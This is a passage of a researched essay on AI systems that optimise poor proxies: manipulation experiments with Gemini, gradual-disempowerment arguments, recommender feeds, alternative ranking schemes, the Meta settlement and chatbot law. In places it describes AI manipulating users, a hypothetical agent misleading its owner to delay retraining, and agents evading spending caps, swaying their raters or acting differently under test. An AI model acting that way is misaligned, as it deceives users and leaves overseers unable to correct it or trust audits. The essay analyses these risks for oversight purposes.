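Google DeepMind tested whether a model would use manipulative tactics and whether they worked (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider a public policy, two invented investment funds or two invented food supplements. Some participants read cards that favoured one side, and the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency, and told the other not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

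Another language model checked the replies in the policy conversations and flagged at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of those from the first version and 8.8% of those from the second. So an objective alone can produce some manipulation, even when the model is also told not to deceive.

More manipulation usually did not mean more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model were better than the cards at changing people's opinions and getting them to sign petitions, and the two versions did not differ significantly. Both did even better on investments, where they also affected whether people staked a bonus. On supplements, the version told to manipulate changed more people's minds than the cards did, while the other version was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing beliefs. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion, though the model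 may have tried them mostly on people who were already resisting.

A company therefore can't judge how much influence its system has by counting manipulative phrases. If calm, one-sided information works best, a system trained on results will learn to provide it. Customers may then end up with a poor investment without reading anything that looks manipulative.

Neither team tested premise 4 directly, because the researchers chose which side the models argued and told them to persuade. Williams and colleagues came closer, since their models learned from ratings alone to manipulate simulated users. No system in these studies could choose freely between improving a product and persuading people to buy it.

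### Losing control slowly

Severe harm may not require any single system to do something dramatic. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a 2019 essay called *What failure looks like*, and others have extended it:

1. Companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems, because the systems do well on the measures these organisations track.
2. The systems improve what is easy to measure much faster than what is hard to measure.
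3. As organisations come to need people less, they have less reason to respond to what people want.
4. By the time people see what they have lost, they can no longer reverse it.

In *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, Clarke summarises the essay and stresses that this world looks great at first, with most people much richer than they are today. In his summary, AI systems take over jobs including law enforcement. A police force might, for example, use software designed to reduce reported crime. The software could do this by catching burglars, but also by making the online reporting form longer so that fewer people complete it. The minister would see the figures fall, praise the software and extend it to more towns.

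Christiano explained premise 4 in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He compared widespread delegation to having 100 billion new employees who do all the work. He said that eventually nobody could roll back the change, because almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world wouldn't want it rolled back.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) develops the argument and claims that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems that run society. This depends heavily on premise 3. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and purchases. A government that relies on oil revenue can neglect its citizens more easily than one that relies on income tax, and a government funded by the output of machines might be in a similar position.

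Premise 2 is open to challenge. It assumes, as *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* points out, that the gap between easy and hard goals is much larger for machine learning than for people and human institutions. That gap may be narrowing. In the experiments on X, a language model could recognise hostile political posts, which click counts could not do. Better AI can therefore make some neglected values easier to measure. But a model's judgement of hostility is still a proxy, and a system that optimised hard for that judgement would probably exploit its mistakes.

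The most common reply is that institutions adapt. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. That would give people time to notice problems and write rules. They also expect companies to test a system in minor roles before trusting it with important ones, which would screen out a system that took its instructions absurdly literally.

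The record of commercial AI partly supports them. OpenAI reversed its sycophantic update within days, after users mocked it. But the states' agreement with Meta over teenagers' mental health came well over a decade after Instagram began. Institutions seem to correct obvious failures much faster than hidden or disputed ones, and a system that performs well on the official measures would produce hidden ones. Testing in minor roles helps less if the harm only appears once many organisations use similar systems. People also need votes, courts and bargaining power to make institutions adapt, and under premise 3 they would be losing these.

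*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a different weakness in such scenarios. They assume that technical progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. AI needs chip factories, power stations and paying customers, which a society that stopped functioning might not sustain. The two trends are compatible, though, because an economy can run its factories well and still treat most people badly. Those who find these scenarios plausible still need to explain how far human influence could fall before the disruption slowed technical progress.

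### Are recommenders good evidence about powerful AI?

Recommender systems are the largest test so far of what happens when rich, skilled companies optimise a poor proxy. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon describe thousands of engineers using the best available machine learning to raise metrics that are only weakly correlated with what users care about. Because these companies deployed such objectives for years, it seems unlikely that every developer of more powerful systems will avoid the same mistake.

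Vendrov and Nixon propose working on recommenders partly as practice for more powerful AI, since both have to learn from limited human feedback and withstand attempts to game them. They guess that aligning recommenders would solve between 1% and 10% of the wider problem. They also estimate the direct harm from poor recommendations. People spent roughly 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human life every year. If poor recommendations made that time 1% worse, the annual loss would equal a million years of healthy life. But the 1% is an assumption, and Vendrov writes that he has very low confidence that the numbers mean anything.

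Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the power-seeking paper, objected that the essay offered hardly any evidence of harm. Of its four sources, two were news articles, one was about what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one was about phones and thinking ability. He was unsure whether recommenders were a major problem, and added that anyone mainly concerned about powerful AI should work on that directly. A note added to the essay in October 2021 conceded that the evidence of specific harms was "quite weak and speculative".

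Later experiments have mostly supported Shah's caution, since switching X's ranked feed on or off had no detectable effect on well-being. Even if more than a decade of optimising for engagement has done fairly modest measurable damage, poor proxies could still be very dangerous, because a feed may not have had the means to do worse.

Recommenders are narrow systems, and commenters on the essay disagreed about whether they plan at all. One argued that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning can already carry out complex new sequences of actions towards a goal. Another replied that most systems trained this way are better understood as repeating what worked in the past, with a few very large game-playing programs as possible exceptions. If the second commenter is right, the fact that a feed has never tried to prevent a change to its objective is no evidence about whether a planning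 agent would.

Recommenders show that companies choose targets that are easy to measure and can be slow to abandon them after learning of their faults, which supports the argument about slow loss of control. They also provide some evidence about influence, because X's algorithm seems to have shifted some people's opinions, though not necessarily because doing so raised engagement. They provide almost no evidence about whether a system would gather resources or resist retraining.

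Success with recommenders would be just as hard to interpret. Vendrov and Nixon worry that it could give people false confidence in AI, and that the methods behind it might stop working on more capable systems.

### Conflict with the owner and conflict with the public

Recommenders mostly did what the companies that owned them wanted, and the main conflict was between those companies and other people. A feed that keeps teenagers awake, for example, may serve its owner well. Many warnings about AI concern a different problem, in which systems do things their owners never wanted. The agent that misleads the shop's owner to delay its retraining is an example, even if its customers are happy.

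The distinction isn't perfectly sharp for real companies, because the feed with more clickbait eventually hurt Facebook too. But Facebook could change the formula whenever it chose.

Methods that make AI follow its owner's wishes would deal with the shop agent, but could leave the people its owner wants to exploit worse off. A perfectly obedient pricing system is very good at finding the most that each customer will pay. Competition and law can restrain the owner, but they are much less effective against a system that its owner can't control.

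Persuasive AI could widen the conflict with the public. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence might shift towards governments and large companies that can pay for the best systems. It might also shift towards the companies that build these systems, since they decide which positions their models will argue for. If two rival campaigns used the same model, they might not notice that it argued slightly better for one side. Hackenburg's team also sees a possible benefit, since cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents.

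An AI system that pleases its owner and its users can gain resources and protection from shutdown without pursuing them. A company that earns a lot from a system has a reason to give it more access and to oppose rules that would limit it, and people who like using the system may defend it as well. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, many of its remaining users protested, although the model had done nothing to organise them.

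## What could be optimised instead, and what would make companies do it?

The simplest alternative to engagement-based ranking is to show posts in chronological order, but people then use the platform much less. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the 2020 election experiments, people with a roughly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Companies are therefore more likely to consider feeds that still use predictions to rank posts, but take into account something besides engagement.

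### Asking people and judging posts

A platform can ask a random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict the answers, and add the prediction to its ranking formula. Under Twitter's 2023 weights, the post about the friend's puppy scored 0.1175 and the stranger's sneer scored 0.415. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that the viewer would say the puppy post was worth their time, and a 20% chance for the sneer. The puppy post then ranks first if the prediction has a weight above about 0.74.

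Real predictions are much weaker than that. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. A well-calibrated model with so little information keeps most of its predictions near the average. If it gave the puppy 45% and the sneer 35%, the weight would have to be about 3 to change the order. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses surveys while still ranking posts almost entirely by engagement.

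Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The experts' view that such surveys can improve retention rests on the platforms' own data, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for it.

Surveys are harder to game than buttons because the platform chooses whom to ask, so an author can't send a hundred friends to answer. Authors can still learn what kind of post the model overrates. The company can also influence the result by choosing the question. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

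A quality score rates the post itself, regardless of who sees it. It can come from paid raters, a model trained on their ratings, or a simple rule. For example, Facebook has considered how much traffic a website gets from outside Facebook, although the owner of a junk site could buy such traffic. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. Like Facebook's long experiment with clickbait, this suggests that how much engagement a company loses by promoting better content depends partly on how long it is willing to wait.

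Buttons such as "not interested" give a sparse but useful signal. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, adding a prediction of dislike to the ranking reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. Some people press these buttons strategically, for instance by reporting posts they disagree with, so some platforms limit how much the signals count.

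Optimising for well-being would be more direct, but changes in ranking usually move it by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over one to six months. A standard experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to detect a 0.05 SD effect reliably, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01 SD. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about "meaningful social interactions", its stand-in for well-being, it found no difference in general well-being.

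### Approval across divides

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people who usually disagree both approve of. *Bridging Systems* (2023), by Ovadya and Thorburn, contrasts it with engagement-based ranking in a simple example where the post that both political parties like comes first and the most divisive post comes last. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which reports on a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, gives a very simple formula:

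score of an item = the lowest approval rate it gets in any group

Suppose 95% of group A and 15% of group B approve of one post, while 50% of group A and 45% of group B approve of a second post. If the groups are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval (55% against 47.5%). But its bridging score is only 15%, compared with 45% for the second post.

This formula gives every group a veto, so the choice of groups matters a lot. It also favours whatever both sides already accept, so a dull statement might score well while a true one that one side refuses to believe would score badly.

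The best-known working system is X's Community Notes, in which users write short notes to add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note 1 (helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 0 (not helpful). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the model that the system fits to these ratings:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*_u + *i*_n + *f*_u × *f*_n

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*_u is how generously the user rates notes, and *i*_n is how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint by the note's. The program infers viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without being told who is on the left or the right. X normally shows a note to the public only if *i*_n is above 0.40.

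To see why a large majority isn't enough, suppose that *μ* is 0.3, all users are equally generous, and two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. One camp gives note A an average rating of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Ignoring the small penalties that keep the numbers in check, the best fit is *i*_n = 0.2 and *f*_n = 0.4, so X doesn't show the note. Note B averages 0.8 in one camp and 0.7 in the other, so its *i*_n is 0.45 and X shows it. If note A's supporters outnumber its opponents by nine to one, its average rating is 0.82, which is higher than either camp's rating of note B. But its *i*_n is still 0.2, because the viewpoint term accounts for the rest of its support.

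The system is cautious about rating notes helpful. Of the 1.85 million written by January 2025, 7.9% had that rating and 88.1% still needed more ratings. The system also places viewpoints on a single dimension, so a note could unite left and right but split people along another line, such as religion. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X does this to avoid overfitting (mistaking chance patterns for real ones) and expects to add more dimensions as the data grow.

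Selvam and colleagues also found that coordinated accounts could fake agreement on some lower-quality notes, and X has since added defences. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, so they had access to the system but also an interest in showing that it could be fixed.

Meta, TikTok and Google now use similar systems for notes. But choosing notes is a much smaller task than ranking a feed, and success at it doesn't show how much less people would use a bridging feed. In an internal Facebook study of comments in 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, content that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than content that drew it from only one side.

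### Ranking by declared values

A platform could also let users say what they want more of. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the program multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Suppose a user sets caring to 1, power to −0.5 and the rest to 0. A post about nursing a sick neighbour (caring 5, power 0) scores 5, while a boast about firing someone (caring 0, power 6) scores −3. This is still a weighted sum, but it uses what the post expresses instead of how the viewer will react, and the user chooses the weights.

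In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side. In 76.1% of trials, they correctly picked the one ranked by a value they held, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the values' weights themselves. They recognised their feed 72.6% of the time if they had changed one value, and 61.5% if they had changed more than one.

When 47 people could adjust all 19 values, the order of their feeds had an average correlation of only 0.06 with X's order. The researchers take this to mean that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see, but the correlation alone doesn't show that, since a randomly shuffled feed would also have a correlation of about zero. People could also tell their feed from a shuffled one, which is a better sign that the method works.

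These experiments tested whether people could recognise the feeds, not whether they would keep using them. Most people would probably never adjust 19 sliders. People who write posts could also learn to make self-promotion sound caring. Because the program only reordered posts that X's algorithm had already chosen, engagement still determined which posts were available. This was also partly true of the feed that Milli's group built from users' answers.

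### Limits on extreme content

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues that assigned 2,000 American partisans to different Bluesky feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", lowered the ranking of people who post very often and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. The researchers could write all three algorithms because Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds. Researchers testing a different feed usually have to alter the output of an algorithm they can't see.

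The engagement-based feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one. After the election, its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

The engagement-based feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, which suggests that a company could give it up without losing much. But with fewer than 700 people per feed, the experiment could easily have missed a 1% or 2% fall in activity, which would matter to a company. Bluesky's users also lean left, and two months is too short to show much about retention.

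The diversified feed combined several changes, so it's unclear which helped. Someone who posts a hundred times a day could avoid the limit on frequent posters by using several accounts, and a hostile author could avoid the toxicity filter by writing politely. The limit could also hide a useful account, such as one that posts flood warnings.

### Why a company may turn down a better objective

Suppose two companies compete for the same users, and each can keep its engagement-based feed or switch to a better one that people use less. The invented figures below are one company's yearly profit in billions of dollars.

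| | Rival keeps its feed | Rival switches |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its feed | 10 | 12 |
| Company switches | 7 | 9 |

A company earns $3 billion more by keeping the old feed, whatever its rival does, because some of the time that users stop spending on one app goes to the other. If both companies switched, each would lose only $1 billion, but neither has a reason to go first. A company that has to switch anyway gains $2 billion if its rival does the same, so it would be willing to pay quite a lot to anyone who could make the rival switch.

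The table is based on the assumption that a better feed lowers profit. If users of the better feed stay longer over the years, as YouTube's test suggests they might, a company could profit by switching even if its competitors didn't. It would still have to accept lower figures for several months, which is far longer than a typical A/B test lasts.

### The Meta settlement

Meta's August 2026 settlement with American states includes a payment of this kind. The states had accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and of hiding the risks, which Meta denied. Meta settled in the second week of a trial in Oakland, and the judge approved the deal within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

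Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. About $12.1 billion of this is guaranteed. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that a separate deal with Texas for more than $1 billion brings the total to roughly $18 billion.

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes the main changes for users under 18:

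- They get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, unless a parent lifts the limit.
- The apps block their feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. and mute most notifications during school hours.
- Prompts appear after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes.
- They can turn off autoplay and choose a feed that isn't personalised.

The limits tighten if other platforms agree to similar terms. The California Attorney General says the daily limit would then fall to one hour and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

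Meta would also have to pay the remaining $5 billion, but only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept "substantively equivalent obligations" and comparable payments, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). (Meta's own account names only TikTok and YouTube.) The condition gives the states a $5 billion incentive to pursue Meta's competitors. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a "bounty" and says she has found no precedent for it.

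Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, says the deal works in the opposite way to the 1998 settlement between American states and tobacco companies, which reduced a company's payments if it lost market share to companies that hadn't signed. But in both cases a company pays less while its competitors stay out. The difference is that a tobacco company had to lose customers to get the reduction, whereas Meta keeps its $5 billion if competitors refuse to join, even if no teenagers leave Instagram for TikTok.

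Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. It has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, and it shows how little one company's limit can do. If Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat each allowed one hour a day, a teenager could still spend four hours on them.

The $17.1 billion is unlikely to change Meta's basic incentives. Spread evenly over ten years, it is $1.71 billion a year. Meta made about $16 billion in profit in a single quarter, and at that rate the yearly payment is less than 3% of its annual profit.

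The deal also doesn't change what the default feed optimises for. Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (2026) points out that teenagers will get the engagement-optimised feed unless they opt out. The default matters because, in internal Meta figures quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The time limit and hidden likes, which apply by default, should therefore affect far more teenagers than the optional feed. During the permitted two hours, Meta can still choose the posts most likely to keep a teenager scrolling, and infinite scroll remains.

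An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, and so could check whether the changes help. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies online platforms, expects the reports to stay confidential (quoted by Bansal and Hendrix). If they do, parents may have no way to see the results.

### After Meta's deal

A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama. Keller reports that the state gets $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle too. TikTok is therefore paying Alabama to encourage other states to accept terms that Keller considers weak compared with Meta's. Digital Trends' *TikTok agrees to daily usage limits for teens* (2026) lists "a default non-personalized feed for teen users" among those terms. If teenagers get this feed automatically, it would change what most of their feeds are optimised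 for. But Meta uses similar wording for a feed that teenagers may choose as their default, so teenagers on TikTok may also have to opt in.

States negotiate such deals partly because American courts often reject laws with the same effect. A court blocked a Virginia law that would have set a one-hour daily limit, as IAPP's *A View from DC* explains. A voluntary settlement doesn't face the same free-speech objections under the First Amendment. Keller sees this as a problem because the public and the young people affected get no real chance to challenge the terms.

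Congress could set one rule for every platform, so that no company gains by holding out. Blackburn (2026), in *After Meta’s Historic Settlement, Congress Must Protect Children Online*, says a Senate committee passed her Kids Online Safety Act in September 2026. The bill would require platforms to prevent foreseeable dangers to children. The full Senate had not yet voted on it when she wrote, and it could face the same constitutional objections as the state laws.

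### Verdicts and European rules

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing platforms harmful to young people and awarded $6 million. Meta makes that much profit in about 50 minutes. But NPR reports thousands of cases against social media companies. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won as much, the total would be $18 billion, about the size of Meta's deals with the states. Many will probably win less or nothing, and appeals can overturn awards.

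Mondaq reports that the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and enabling child exploitation. A judge later added $567 million. Such verdicts make harm more expensive but don't specify what a company should optimise. The company then has a reason to find the cheapest way to reduce its liability, which could be a better ranking formula or just a more prominent warning.

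European law regulates design more directly. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the act, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. The finding doesn't decide the case, and TikTok can contest it. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and require changes to the recommender and the other features.

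According to Mondaq, Brazil, Spain, Britain, Malaysia, Canada and France have followed Australia in moving to restrict children's access to social media. These restrictions can protect children from feeds that optimise for a poor objective, but they leave those feeds unchanged for everyone else.

### Rules for chatbots

In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI. Their claims are still unproven, even with the company's earlier admission that it had put too much weight on replies users liked. A court order would change the chatbot's objective only if it affected training, for example by barring OpenAI from using thumbs-up ratings or return visits as a reward. Damages would leave OpenAI to decide what to reward, as they do with Meta.

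California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is software. New York requires similar reminders for users of any age. These reminders may interrupt a long conversation, but companies can still train chatbots on whatever keeps people talking.

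An early draft of the California bill would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other techniques that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part. The restriction would have been hard to enforce, because a chatbot trained on engagement can learn such techniques without anyone at the company intending it. A rule about which signals companies may train on would be easier to check, if an auditor could inspect the training records.

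### Which measures would work on agents?

Some of the measures change what a system is optimised for, while others only limit the results. They also differ in how well they would work on an agent that buys, sells and negotiates by itself.

| Measure | Effect on the objective | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and quality scores | Changes it, depending on their weight | Ratings from people the agent can't influence |
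| Approval across groups | Changes it | A score based on how every party to a deal fares |
| Declared values | Changes it | Written instructions about acceptable conduct |
| Penalties for toxic posts | Changes part of it | Penalties for lying or breaking promises |
| Time limits and night blocks | Caps its effects | Limits on spending and access |
| Damages and fines | Changes the owner's incentives | Liability for what the agent does |

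A bridging score, which here would rate a sale by the smaller of the buyer's and seller's gains, could help separate extraction from value creation. A kettle that costs $20 to make, sells for $30 and is worth $50 to its buyer gives the seller $10 and the buyer $20, so the sale scores 10. If the AI agent selling it raises the price to $40, the seller gains $20 and the buyer $10, and the score is still 10. If the agent instead charges $40 for a better kettle that also costs $20 to make but is worth $60 to the buyer, both sides gain $20 and the score doubles. The score would still reward raising the original kettle's price to $35, where both sides gain $15, but no further.

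Such a score requires knowing what the kettle is worth to the buyer. Unlike a feed, a shopkeeping agent can talk to the people who answer its surveys and influence what they say. It might tell the buyer that her old kettle is dangerous, which would make her value the new one more, or offer her a discount for a good rating. The ratings would have to come from someone independent, preferably weeks later. Simulated penalties for shifting users' preferences have a similar problem, because they require a record of what people wanted before the system influenced them.

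Caps carry over more easily because they don't require anyone to measure what people want. If an agent can spend only $500, it can't lose more than that, however bad its objective is. But unlike a feed with a two-hour limit, an agent can look for ways around its cap. If it may spend up to $500 on each purchase, it could split a $2,000 order into four. The owner therefore needs a limit on total spending, enforced by a bank or by software that the agent doesn't control. Revising the objective at intervals also works only if the agent can't interfere with the revision.

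Agents would also be harder to audit than a feed. Meta's auditor can examine records of what the feed showed to real teenagers, and the feed doesn't behave differently when it is being audited. An agent might behave differently if it detects signs of a test, so its auditor would need records of what it did with real customers and money, as well as its test results.
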